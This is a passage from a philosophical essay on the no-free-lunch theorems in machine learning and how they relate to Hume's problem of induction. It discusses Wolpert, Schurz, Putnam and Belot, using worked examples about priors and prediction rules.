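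Schurz adds, not quite correctly, that a method can beat guessing in the long run on precisely those sequences that lack at least one of the two properties. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write each result down twice, then with probability one the resulting sequence has a limiting frequency of one half and no program generates it. Yet anyone who predicts that the second entry in each pair will repeat the first is right about three quarters of the time. Schurz's conclusion still holds, because under the state-uniform prior the hits and misses of any method with definite predictions behave like tosses of a fair coin, so its success rate converges to one half with probability one. Since the computable methods can be put in a numbered list, someone with this prior is certain that none of them will beat chance in the long run.

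Bayesians often answer worries about priors by saying that enough evidence will wash out a prior's influence. Schurz (*In Search for Optimal Methods*, 2023) replies that no amount of evidence can wash out the state-uniform prior, and that for any finite amount of evidence there is some other prior that prevents learning from it.

A mixture of the two uniform priors illustrates both points. Suppose the eater gives 99 per cent of the probability to the state-uniform prior, which treats oatmeal as random, and 1 per cent to the frequency-uniform one. After nine tasty mornings, the probability of a tenth is 0.64, and after twenty the probability of another is 0.95, almost what Laplace's rule gives. If the frequency-uniform share is one in a trillion instead, twenty tasty mornings leave the probability at one half to several decimal places, and it takes about fifty to change the eater's mind. If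 the share is exactly zero, the probability stays at one half however many tasty mornings there are.

### White's thesis

In *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015), Roger White claims that most sequences favour induction. If that were true, someone who had no information, and therefore gave all sequences equal weight, would have a reason to expect induction to succeed.

White had in mind orderly sequences such as 11001100, where a reasoner can spot the repeating block and expect it to continue. But orderly sequences are rare. Only 112 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten outcomes, about 11 per cent, contain eight or more outcomes of the same kind.

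The strong theorem refutes White's thesis for rules that always make a definite prediction, but Schurz's refutation is less secure for rules that may abstain. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, he infers from the weak theorem that if one method has high success in more sequences than another, it must also have low success in more. This does not follow, because the weak theorem fixes only average success.

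The cautious majority rule over three mornings is a counterexample. Suppose a "high" success rate is at least 80 per cent and a "low" one is below 20 per cent. The rule then scores high in two histories, TTT and NNN, and low in none, while its opposite scores high in none and low in two. White's thesis is true of the pair at these thresholds. It is false of the pair if the thresholds are 60 and 40 per cent, because the cautious rule then scores high in two histories and low in four, while its opposite scores high in four and low in two.

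White could therefore say that this form of induction has more spectacular successes and fewer disasters than its opposite, but not that anyone should expect it to do better on average. So Schurz is right that equal weights over sequences cannot show induction to be reliable.

A small case also supports Schurz's conjecture that the thesis fails for whole families of inductive rules. The case uses majority induction and the rule for pairs of outcomes, which falls back on majority induction whenever it would otherwise abstain. With four outcomes, at least one of the two rules gets three or more predictions right in 8 of the 16 sequences, and at least one of their opposites also does so in 8.

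### Wolpert's defence

Wolpert denies assuming that all possible worlds are equally probable. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* he writes that nobody should interpret the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution, which serves only as a tool for proving other results. In his reply to Schurz he calls it "a category error" to read any epistemic assumption into them. He adds that anyone who does believe all targets are equally probable must conclude that all algorithms perform equally well, but this conclusion is only as legitimate as the belief.

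The tool reveals the trade-off that Schaffer presented as a conservation law. This trade-off holds whatever the actual target is, so it does not depend on any view of the world. Wolpert and Macready compared results of this kind to a skeleton, which the probabilities of a particular application flesh out.

Wolpert wrote in his 1996 paper, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, that some algorithms tend to work better than others in practice because the real distribution of targets is not uniform. He was asking what anyone can prove about an algorithm without making assumptions about the targets.

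Wolpert argues that knowing the real world is not uniform doesn't, by itself, tell us which algorithm to use. He is answering critics, who often say that the theorems are irrelevant to the real world because it is plainly not uniform. Some non-uniform distributions give no algorithm an advantage. Suppose, for example, that an even number of the eight kinds of oatmeal are tasty. Half of the 256 targets then have probability zero and the others are equally probable, which is far from uniform. But after the eater has tried six kinds, each of the other two is still tasty with probability 1/2, and every algorithm has an expected error of one half. Only an eater who had tried seven kinds could work out the eighth.

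Other departures from a uniform prior favour the wrong algorithm. Wolpert illustrates this with the earlier choice between predicting the more common verdict and predicting the less common one. If the only possible targets are "all tasty" and "none tasty", cross-validation is always right about the untried cases and anti-cross-validation is always wrong. The theorems imply that anti-cross-validation does better than chance under some other prior. Cross-validation then does worse than chance, because the two procedures always make opposite predictions here. Someone who knows only that the true prior is not uniform cannot tell which procedure it favours.

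Rao, Gordon and Spears showed that generalisation performance is conserved under some non-uniform distributions, and other authors have cited such results to argue that the theorems do not depend on uniformity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded, because the results still require a symmetry that not all distributions have. The example of the even number supports them, since its distribution is not uniform but six bowls still give no more information about a seventh than they would under the uniform one. These extensions add to the worlds in which learning fails, but they do not show that anyone should expect to live in one.

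### Averaging over priors

Wolpert's remaining argument is that the theorems also hold for a uniform average over all priors. In his 1996 paper, he therefore called uniform distributions "the average case" rather than a pathological one.

Schurz is right to object that this only moves the uniform prior up a level. An algorithm's expected loss under a mixture of priors is the average of its expected losses under each prior. Averaging results over many priors is therefore the same as using their average as a single prior, so only the form of that average prior matters.

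To show that the distribution is uniform, Schurz considers an event that is either 1 or 0, where 1 has probability p. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average value of p is one half, so 1 and 0 are equally probable. This is correct for a single event. But the theorems are about sequences, and if p is the bias of a repeatedly tossed coin, the example supports the opposite conclusion. The probability of two 1s is the average of p², which is 1/3, while the probability of 1 followed by 0 is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6.

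The next table compares this with an average over every possible distribution on the four sequences of length two.

| Sequence | All coin biases equally likely | All distributions equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Probability of a second 1 after a first | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first column of probabilities is the frequency-uniform prior, under which a person learns from experience, and the second is the state-uniform prior. A distribution on the four sequences is any four non-negative numbers that add up to one, and coin biases produce only a small subset of these. For instance, no coin gives probability 1/2 to each of 10 and 01 and none to the other two. When all distributions are weighted evenly, each sequence has the same average probability by symmetry. Wolpert proves this in an appendix on search algorithms, and his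 proof supports Schurz's diagnosis better than Schurz's own illustration does.

The comparison also weakens the claim that the uniform distribution is the average case. It is the average of all possible priors, weighted equally. Someone who considers only coins, and gives every possible bias equal weight, also averages over many priors but arrives at Laplace's rule. Anyone who prefers the wider class, or equal weights within it, is again choosing a prior.

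Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert anticipated this objection. He wrote that a critic who says some priors are more likely than others has moved the argument up a level, where the same mathematics applies, because one can average over all the ways of weighting the priors. The critic can question that average too, so moving up a level helps neither side. At each level, all algorithms are equal under even weights but not under some uneven weights, and no higher level gives a reason for choosing the weights.

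### Who has to justify what

In 1996 Wolpert argued that people have no formal justification for using an algorithm unless they can show that the true prior is one under which it beats random guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics in computer science accepted this burden too readily. Rao, Gordon and Spears conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and hoped that further testing of physical theories would lead to a reasonable estimate of the true prior. In 2005 Giraud-Carrier and Provost proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", that the process presenting us with learning problems does not make them all equally probable. Wolpert could agree with all of this and still ask what justified it. Relying on tested physical theories means relying on experience, and Hume's second horn rules that out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert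 to justify his own distribution, which he has not done.

The two sides are partly defending different claims. One is that nobody has given an a priori reason to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation, and the other is that the two are equally good. Wolpert's burden of proof fits the first claim, because anyone who calls an algorithm reliable needs to give an argument. The second is also a positive claim, and it requires something like the uniform prior. Having no reason to think that the next bowl will be bad doesn't give an eater a reason to think that the chances are even.

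In a 1992 paper, Wolpert wrote that a completely random universe "cannot be ruled out on an a priori basis", and that a priori reasoning alone therefore cannot determine how to generalise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this is weaker than his later claim that there are no a priori distinctions between algorithms. Their objection does not refute the weaker claim, which requires only that a random universe be possible.

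Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what it means to assign a probability to a learning situation, as Wolpert does with his distribution P(f). Standard learning theory assumes only that some unknown distribution produces the cases and their labels. If P(f) expresses someone's degrees of belief, choosing a uniform distribution needs a defence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that logic alone makes the uniform prior the correct way to represent ignorance.

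P(f) could instead describe physical chances. Wolpert once suggested that someone who knew enough about physics, the boundary conditions of the universe and human psychology could calculate P(f) exactly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this idea unclear without an account of what the chances are, and they see little reason to believe that learning problems come from any objective distribution, let alone a uniform one.

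In his reply to Schurz, Wolpert rejects the idea that the uniform distribution governs the universe or captures our ignorance. The theorems therefore hold as mathematics without either assumption, but their use is limited. All algorithms make the same total number of mistakes across the eight possible histories of three mornings, but this helps someone choose between them only if they have a view about how much each history should count.

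### Sequences, frequencies or causes

The traditional argument for equal weights is the *principle of indifference*: if someone has no more reason to expect one possibility than another, they should give both the same probability. It is hard to say which possibilities the principle applies to. After nine tasty mornings, an eater who is indifferent between sequences still gives the next morning a 1/2 probability of being tasty, while one who is indifferent between frequencies gives it 10/11. Schurz concludes that the demand for a uniform distribution is "seriously ambiguous" and that there is no objective way to resolve the ambiguity, since every prior is biased in some respect.

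The frequency-uniform prior permits learning, but it is biased because it ignores order. Suppose bad and good mornings have alternated for ten days, beginning with a bad one. Five of the ten were good, so Laplace's rule gives the next morning a probability of 6/12 of being good, as if there were no pattern. Another eater might be indifferent between all possible values of the chance that a bad morning follows a good one. Four of the good mornings were followed by a morning already on record, which was bad each time, so this eater gives a bad eleventh morning a probability of 5/6. Being indifferent about frequencies therefore doesn't settle the prediction, because it also depends on which frequencies are chosen.

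Laplace's prior also rules out universal laws. After nine tasty mornings, it gives the next one a probability of 10/11, but it gives only 1/10 to the next ninety all being tasty and zero to every future bowl being tasty. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) recounts how the mathematician Harold Jeffreys tried to fix this in the twentieth century by changing the prior to reserve some probability for the hypothesis that the event always happens. If the reserved share is one half and the rest is spread evenly over the possible chances, nine tasty mornings raise the probability of the law to 10/11. The paper concludes that this moves the problem of induction without solving it. The example supports that conclusion, since the law becomes probable only because it was given a substantial share at the start.

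The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a more principled way to choose, which is to apply indifference first to the possibilities that explain the others. The chance that a bowl is tasty helps explain the number of good mornings and their order, but the order does not explain the chance. So the eater should spread probability evenly over the possible chances, which leads to Laplace's rule and supports induction.

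This proposal gives a reason for preferring frequencies to sequences without appealing to induction. But it yields learning only if all the mornings share a single chance. Suppose instead that each morning has its own chance, and that the eater spreads probability evenly over its possible values, independently for each morning. The average chance is one half every time, so indifference about causes again gives each sequence of ten mornings a probability of 1/1,024, which is the state-uniform prior.

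The noisy version of the theorem has this structure, which is why nothing carries over from one kind of oatmeal to another. Whether an eater can learn therefore depends on whether the same cause operates in the cases already seen and those still to come. Assuming that it does is very nearly assuming the uniformity of nature, which indifference does not imply. A defender of Huemer's proposal could argue that one constant cause is a better explanation than ten unrelated ones, but this further principle would need its own defence.

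Some authors propose replacing indifference with a bias towards more structured problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defends such a bias.

### The appeal to physics

Wolpert also makes an empirical argument. He takes Schurz to recommend the frequency-uniform prior, and objects that statistical physics is built on a prior that is uniform over patterns. Physicists may model a magnet as a large number of "spins", each of which points up or down. The standard method, the *microcanonical ensemble*, gives the same probability to every arrangement of the spins that has a given total energy. The distribution of the share of spins that point up is therefore far from uniform. Wolpert notes that in the limit of infinitely many spins this share takes a single value with certainty, and that ordinary thermodynamics relies on this. He concludes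 that a frequency-uniform prior conflicts with thousands of experiments, perhaps tens of thousands.

Schurz answers that he never recommended the frequency-uniform prior, which is the choice of Laplace's followers. He only objects to a theorem that relies on the state-uniform prior. He also accuses Wolpert of confusing two kinds of probability. The distribution of spins in a magnet is an objective fact that physicists discover by experiment. A prior in the philosopher's sense is a degree of belief held before any experiment, so facts about magnets do not refute it.

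The second answer is the important one. Suppose a follower of Laplace inspects a thousand spins from a magnet in which half the spins point up, and finds 500 of each. Laplace's rule now gives the next spin a probability of 501/1,002, or one half, of pointing up, which agrees with the physicists. This person can learn from the experiments that Wolpert cites. Someone who starts from the state-uniform prior cannot, and would still give the next spin a probability of one half even if all thousand had pointed up.

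Wolpert's other example is the maximum entropy procedure, which statisticians use to infer a probability distribution from known averages. He stresses that it is a successful form of inductive inference and that it relies on a uniform prior over patterns. This is true, but its success comes from the known average. If the eater is told that exactly nine of ten mornings are tasty, and treats all sequences with that total as equally likely, each morning has a 9/10 probability of being tasty. The total includes mornings that the eater has not yet seen. Someone who has observed only some of the mornings has to infer the total from that sample, which is an inductive step that is impossible under the state-uniform prior.

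The physical evidence raises the same difficulty for Wolpert's argument as a whole. Physicists trust the microcanonical ensemble because its predictions have succeeded many times, and they expect them to keep succeeding. Someone who gave equal probability to every possible sequence of laboratory results could not have learned to expect this from any number of experiments.

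## Results that need no averaging over worlds

Even someone who rejects equal weights can prove a weaker no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would replace the claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent with the claim that there is no universal learner. For every algorithm that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another such algorithm performs well.

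In the example of three mornings, "same as yesterday" is wrong every time in the history NTN, while a rule that predicts N, T and N in that order, whatever happens, is right every time. Every algorithm for this problem has a history in which it is always wrong, and some rule predicts each history perfectly. These results don't depend on how probable the histories are. Someone who thinks that NTN almost never happens can accept that there is no universal learner and still expect "same as yesterday" to do much better than its opposite.

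The weaker claim is false for some learning problems. Suppose only one situation is possible, in which a fair coin determines every verdict. All algorithms then have an expected error of one half, so they are equivalent, but there is no situation in which one fails and another succeeds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert's framework becomes a problem of this kind if one treats the uniform distribution as part of the problem. Whether a universal learner exists depends on which situations are possible and on what counts as performing well.

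### The textbook theorem

The computer scientists Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved one version in a standard 2014 textbook. Their theorem uses IID risk, which also counts cases the learner has already seen. Suppose the learner makes at most half as many observations as there are possible cases. Then for every learning algorithm there is a target function and a distribution over the cases for which its expected risk is at least 1/4 and another algorithm's risk is zero.

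The eight kinds of oatmeal illustrate the proof. Suppose all eight are equally likely to come up, and the eater tries four bowls at random, perhaps with repeats. At least four kinds remain untried. As in Wolpert's theorem, any prediction for an untried kind is wrong for half the targets that fit the data.

Averaged over the 256 targets, the algorithm is wrong about each untried kind half the time. At least half of the eight kinds are untried, so the average risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This holds whichever four bowls the eater draws, so it also holds on average over the draws.

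Up to this point the proof averages over targets just as Wolpert does. But if the average of 256 numbers is at least 1/4, at least one of them must be at least 1/4, so the algorithm has an expected risk of at least 1/4 on some target. Weighting the targets differently would change the average but not the risk on the worst target. The average is only a step in the proof and is not part of the result.

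A high expected risk could come from a few samples on which the learner does very badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore add that, on the bad target, the risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If that probability were lower, the expected risk would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. Hirata (2026) verified the whole proof by computer in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

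The bound gets worse for the learner as the number of possible cases grows. If there are k times as many cases as observations, the worst-case expected risk is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With forty yes-or-no features and a million observations, this bound is within one millionth of 1/2, the expected risk of blind guessing.

LORIA's *No free lunch theorems*, a web page from a French computer science laboratory, gives a version for any fixed sample size and notes that it applies even to algorithms that reach the best possible predictions in the limit. Both can be true because the bad target can change with the sample size. For example, an eater faced with an endless list of kinds of oatmeal might memorise every verdict and answer "tasty" for any kind not yet tried. Untried kinds come up more and more rarely, so the eater's IID risk approaches zero whatever the target is. But no fixed number of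 mornings guarantees a low risk, and the theorem rules out only guarantees of that kind.

The other half of the theorem, that some algorithm succeeds on the bad target, is a weak claim, because every target has an algorithm that ignores the data and always gives that target as its answer, with zero risk. There can also be successful algorithms that learn from the data. If smell alone decides the taste, for example, an eater who assumes this needs only one bowl to find out whether reeking oatmeal tastes good or bad. But this eater also succeeds only because the assumption is true.

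The theorem also does not establish how often bad targets occur. Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation both have bad targets, but those for cross-validation may almost never occur while those for anti-cross-validation occur all the time. The equivalence claim ruled this out by weighting all targets equally.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against universal learners in 1963, long before the no-free-lunch theorems were named. He was arguing against Carnap's logic of induction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg explains that Putnam took such a logic to be a design for a machine that extrapolates regularities from data. If there were one correct measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, a machine that used it would be the cleverest possible learning machine,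 but Putnam argued that no such machine can exist.

Putnam placed two conditions on the machine. First, it must eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every sequence that a computer program could generate. Once it has seen enough of the pattern, it must always give the next outcome a probability above one half. Second, the machine's own predictions must be computable. Later authors use this simplified form of the second condition; Putnam's original was slightly weaker and his proof more complicated.

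The conditions conflict because an opponent who knows the eater's method can choose each morning's bowl to defeat it. If the method gives "tasty" a probability above one half, the opponent serves a bad bowl, and otherwise a tasty one. The method then never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half.

Laplace's rule, which agrees with Carnap's c* when there are two outcomes, does badly against this opponent. Before the first morning it gives "tasty" a probability of 1/2, so the opponent serves a tasty bowl. The probability rises to 2/3, and the next bowl is bad. It returns to 1/2, and the next bowl is tasty. It then rises to 3/5, and the next bowl is bad. Tasty and bad bowls alternate forever, but the rule's probabilities never reflect this simple pattern.

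If the method is computable, the opponent can be a program that runs the method on the record so far and outputs an outcome the method rates no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence is therefore computable, but the method fails to detect it, which violates the first condition. The opponent's program can also be used as a prediction method, and it is always right on this sequence. So every computable method fails on some computable sequence that another computable method predicts perfectly.

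Computability matters because somebody must be able to use the second method. An uncomputable method also has a sequence that defeats it, but that sequence may be uncomputable too. An uncomputable method could therefore learn every computable pattern, and Sterkenburg (2026) describes such a method in *Solomonoff Induction*. It gives a positive weight to every computable probability distribution over sequences, predicts with the weighted average, and updates the weights as outcomes come in.

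A short calculation shows why this works for a computable sequence. Suppose the distribution that is certain of the sequence has an initial weight of 1/1,024. However long the record becomes, the mixture's probability for it never falls below 1/1,024. At most ten of the outcomes can therefore be ones to which the mixture gave a probability of one half or less, since eleven would bring the total down to 1/2,048. Putnam's opponent makes every outcome one of this kind. If the mixture were computable, the opponent could do this with a computable sequence, so no program can produce the list that the mixture requires. (Ray Solomonoff tried to escape by relaxing the requirement of computability, but Sterkenburg argues that the attempt fails.)

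Even in principle, the uncomputable mixture would be universal only if nature's patterns or chances were all computable. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, nature does not face the same limits on computability as statisticians do.

Carnap himself replied that Putnam asked for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a law by which the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Putnam had argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so a reconstruction of those methods should too. Carnap thought no physicist would take the law seriously, and wanted his logic to consider only "laws of finite span", in which an outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. Alternation is a law of finite span, so this reply does not defend Laplace's rule, but it does reduce the problem to one that a more flexible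 method might solve.

Putnam also believed that scientists already had a method that met both conditions. They propose hypotheses over time, and at each point accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data. This method settles on any true computable hypothesis if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this is a general scheme, not a particular method. If a program generates the proposals, the whole procedure is computable and the opponent can defeat it. If the proposals come from scientists' imagination, the procedure is no longer an algorithm that takes only data, and Putnam's argument does not apply to it. The same is true of a Bayesian whose prior comes from outside the data.

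### Extrapolators and forecasters

Putnam's argument shows that each method fails somewhere. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) compares methods across all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s without putting a probability distribution on them. He calls results that need no such distribution "absolute", unlike results such as Wolpert's, which depend on a choice of weights.

Belot considers two kinds of learner. An *extrapolator* faces a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each outcome from the ones before it. A *forecaster* faces a *source*, which is a probability distribution over such sequences, and gives a probability for the next outcome instead. It never rules out any finite record of outcomes in advance. Belot compares a source to a set of biased coins with a manual that specifies which coin to toss after each possible record.

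He uses five criteria of success for these learners, labelled NV for "next value" and NC for "next chance". For forecasters, the conditions in the table must hold with probability one according to the source.

| Criterion | What success requires | Is there always a better method? |
|---|---|---|
| NV-learning | Every prediction is right from some point on | Proved |
| Weak NV-learning | The share of right predictions approaches 1 | Proved |
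| Strong NC-learning | The probabilities for all events, even those about the whole infinite future, approach the source's | Proved |
| NC-learning | The probability for the next outcome approaches the source's | Not proved |
| Weak NC-learning | The same, apart from exceptions that become vanishingly rare | Not proved |

The weak criteria are much easier to meet. Suppose good and bad mornings come in runs of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. "Same as yesterday" is wrong whenever a new run begins, so it never NV-learns this sequence. But it makes at most nine mistakes in the first 1,022 mornings, and the share of mistakes shrinks toward zero, so it learns the sequence in the weak sense.

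### Better methods but no best one

The last column of the table refers to what Belot calls "better-but-no-best" results. For any method, another succeeds in every situation where the first does and in some where it doesn't. This second method can be improved in the same way, so no method is the best.

"Same as yesterday" NV-learns exactly those sequences that are constant from some point on. A switching method follows "same as yesterday" while its total number of mistakes is even, and "opposite of yesterday" while the number is odd. If the bowls eventually become constant or eventually alternate, the switching method makes at most one more mistake before it settles on the right rule. It therefore learns every sequence that "same as yesterday" learns, and all the eventually alternating sequences too.

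Putnam's opponent can still defeat the method by serving two bad bowls, then two good ones, and repeating. An eater could add this simple pattern to the method's repertoire, but the opponent would then find another that defeats it.

Belot's general proof works in the same way. It starts with any extrapolator and any finite or infinite list of sequences. The improved method switches after every mistake between the original extrapolator and a second one, which predicts from the first sequence on the list that fits the data. If the original extrapolator learns a sequence, it eventually stops making mistakes on it, so the improved method eventually stops too. The same reasoning shows that the improved method learns every sequence on the list.

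For weak NV-learning, the improved method uses the list sparingly, departing from the original at most n times in the first 2ⁿ outcomes. For strong NC-learning, Belot mixes the original forecaster with the sources on a list, giving half the weight to the forecaster and half to the sources. This can spoil ordinary NC-learning, because a forecaster that approached the true chances before mixing may afterwards keep making occasional large errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit Belot with a better-but-no-best result for every criterion, but he proves it only for these three.

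A method that strictly improves on another appears to contradict Wolpert. Over three mornings, however, the two methods compare as follows.

| History | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" | Mistakes by the switching method |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 3 |
| NNN | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The switching method's success on NTN is offset by extra mistakes on TNN, NNT and NNN, as Wolpert's theorem requires. NV-learning disregards those extra mistakes because it requires only that mistakes eventually stop. Both results are true, but the improvement gives someone who cares about the next three breakfasts no reason to prefer the switching method.

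### Evil twins

Belot's other type of result holds for all five criteria. Every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first method fails. For extrapolators, the twin makes the opposite prediction every time. The twin of "same as yesterday" learns the sequences that eventually alternate, none of which is eventually constant.

A forecaster's twin gives probability 9/10 to the outcome the forecaster considers less likely, or to outcome 0 if the forecaster considers both equally likely. The two forecasts always differ by at least 2/5, so at least one of them is at least 1/5 away from the true chance. The two forecasters therefore cannot both succeed on any source, even in the weak sense.

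In the simplest case, an inductive extrapolator and its counter-inductive twin each NV-learn a countably infinite set of sequences, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each set, every finite record is the beginning of some sequence. By a theorem of Wacław Sierpiński, any two sets of this kind have the same topological structure. Belot concludes that, unless one adds something to the problem, the possibilities that favour induction are on a par with those that favour counter-induction.

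He also takes the results to show that learners face hard choices between methods, which is true of NV-learning only in a limited sense. The twin's successes form a countable list, so the switching construction yields a single method that succeeds wherever either the original or its twin does. An eater who cares only about being right eventually does not have to choose between induction and counter-induction, but will still fail on every sequence that neither learns.

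### How common failure is

Belot argues that these failures vastly outnumber the successes. If an extrapolator NV-learns a sequence, the record up to the extrapolator's last mistake determines the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite records, so each extrapolator learns only countably many sequences, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences.

Under the weak criteria, a method has uncountably many successes and uncountably many failures, so counting them doesn't show whether failure is typical. Belot therefore uses the topological notion of a *meagre* set, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of outcomes to a growing sequence. A set is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished sequence out of it. Against any extrapolator, the second player can use each turn to add as many wrongly predicted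 outcomes as there have been outcomes so far. At least half the predictions are then wrong at the end of each of these turns, so the share of right predictions cannot approach 1. The sequences that an extrapolator weakly learns therefore form a meagre set, and Belot proves a similar result for forecasters.

If both the learner and the sequence must be computable, the set of successes and the set of failures are both countable. Belot then uses a stricter notion of smallness, due to Kurt Mehlhorn, in which a program must be able to carry out the second player's strategy, and again finds that the set of successes is small.

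These comparisons require a chosen way to measure size, though not a probability distribution. Belot acknowledges that the results about meagre sets depend on the choice of topology. He considers the usual topology well motivated for sequences, but less clearly so for sources.

A meagre set can still be probable. In the same game, the second player can always add enough tasty mornings to bring the share of tasty mornings above 90 per cent, so the sequences in which exactly half the mornings are tasty in the long run form a meagre set. The state-uniform prior gives that set a probability of one. Even a countable set can be highly probable, since Jeffreys's prior gives half its weight to a single sequence. The evil twins and the better methods do not depend on any such choice, so they are the firmer part of Belot's case.

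### Problems with a universal learner

All these results allow a very wide range of sequences or targets, but a single method can succeed everywhere when the range is narrower. For example, if the eater knows that flips of a single coin with unknown bias determine every morning's verdict, Laplace's rule NC-learns every source, because its probability for the next bowl approaches the coin's true bias.

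Even here, the result depends on the criterion for learning. Laplace's rule does not strongly NC-learn any coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1. If the bias is 0.7, the long-run share of tasty mornings will be exactly 0.7 with probability 1. Laplace's rule spreads its probability over all possible shares and gives this exact value probability zero, which no finite amount of data can change.

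Belot's construction of better methods can add an infinite list of sequences at once to those a method learns, so every countable family of sequences has an extrapolator that learns all its members. For the extrapolator to be computable, a single program must be able to produce any outcome of any sequence on the list.

Carnap's laws of finite span meet this requirement, at least when they are deterministic. A sequence that follows such a law must eventually repeat a block of outcomes forever, and a program can list all the possible beginnings and blocks, so one computable extrapolator learns every such law. The opponent in Putnam's argument can still defeat this extrapolator, but only with a sequence that never settles into a repeating block. Carnap and Putnam disagreed here about which patterns a learner must be able to find, and each was right about his own version of the problem.

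The family of all computable sequences is also countable, but no program can list them all. Belot reports a theorem by the computer scientist Bārzdiņš that a computable extrapolator can learn a family exactly when some program can produce a list of sequences containing the whole family. Equivalently, there is a common limit on how hard the family's members are to compute.

According to Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys*, two familiar strategies always work for a countable family if one ignores the limits of computation. One is to search a list of possibilities, perhaps in order of simplicity, for the first that fits the data. The other is Bayesian learning. Both become severely limited when the learner has to be a computer program.

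## Whether the theorems restate Hume's argument

Computer scientists often present the no-free-lunch theorems as Hume's argument in mathematical form. *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc 2018) quotes several who do. Giraud-Carrier wrote in 2005 that the theorem "simply restates Hume's famous conclusion about induction having no rational basis", and Pedro Domingos credited Hume with the same observation in a somewhat different form. LORIA's web page traces the subject from Hume's remark that "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience, through Mitchell and Schaffer, to Wolpert. Schurz goes furthest in the talk abstract *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, which suggests that one can regard Wolpert's theorem as "a mathematical proof of Hume's inductive scepticism".

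The theorems are about how often rules of prediction are right. Scepticism is a claim about what people have reason to believe, so deriving it from the theorems takes further premises. Hume's argument contains several that the theorems lack.

### Premise by premise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks Hume's argument into numbered steps. The table lists the main steps alongside any counterparts in the theorems.

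| Step in Hume's argument | Counterpart in the theorems |
|---|---|
| Every argument is either demonstrative or probable | None |
| Inferring the next case from past ones presupposes that nature is uniform | An algorithm can expect to beat chance only if the probable targets suit its predictions |
| No demonstration shows that nature is uniform, because a change in its course is conceivable | Every algorithm fails on some possible target |
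| Every probable argument for uniformity presupposes uniformity | Disputed |
| An argument may not presuppose its own conclusion | None |
| An inference without a supporting chain of reasoning is unjustified | None |

The match in the second row is loose. Hume named one principle that every induction needs, whereas Wolpert's formula requires only some fit between an algorithm and the targets, and that fit may differ between algorithms. But the encyclopedia also describes versions of Hume's argument without this principle, which are directly about what supports the step from the loaves already eaten to the next one. The theorems are closer to these versions because they concern predictions for unseen cases and their proofs never mention uniformity.

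The theorems assume some of the uniformity that Hume questioned. In the problem with eight kinds of oatmeal, a target function gives each kind one permanent verdict, so a kind that tasted bad once will always taste bad. Hume asked why the next loaf of bread should nourish anyone, even though it looks exactly like the earlier ones. His question is more like the problem of the three mornings, where every day is a new case. Even if each kind of oatmeal always tastes the same, we can infer nothing about the untried kinds from the tried ones.

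The two arguments coincide in the third row. Hume asked his readers to imagine snow that tastes of salt. Similarly, for any algorithm, the theorems supply a world that defeats it and can be described without contradiction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore treat the theorems as versions of Hume's first horn. This reading best fits the results that there is no universal learner, because they don't require weighting the worlds. It fits Wolpert's equivalence theorem less well, because that theorem weights the worlds equally, which logic does not require.

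The mathematics helps with the weak point in the first horn, which is that a conceivable failure of induction may still be very improbable. Adding more worlds where induction fails doesn't remove the weakness, because all of them might be improbable. Wolpert's theorem shows that induction has no advantage if all possible worlds are weighted equally. Equal weights are consistent but not compulsory, so the theorem doesn't prove that induction has no advantage under every weighting. But anyone who wants to prove a priori that induction will probably succeed has to defend some other weighting. Hume's examples of conceivable oddities do not establish this requirement.

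This also limits Schurz's suggestion that the theorem proves scepticism. The theorem does so only if equal weights are a premise, and it then proves more than Hume claimed.

### The appeal to experience

If asked why cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation, a statistician will answer partly that it has worked. This answer is open to the objection in Hume's second horn, but not to any result about what a priori reasoning can establish. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find a very similar argument to the second horn in the debate around the theorems, though not in the theorems themselves. Once a priori reasoning has failed, both sides tend to assume that the only remaining way to defend the standard algorithms is to show that the world has a structure that suits them. Nobody can show this without relying on induction, so the debate drifts towards scepticism.

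*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers an example of the defence, rejecting the assumption behind the theorems as absurd in any real situation. It also objects that the theorems make general learning futile, "which contradicts our experience". This objection appeals to past success, which is hard to dispute as evidence that people have learned things. But Hume's argument, rather than Wolpert's, is the one that blocks such an appeal.

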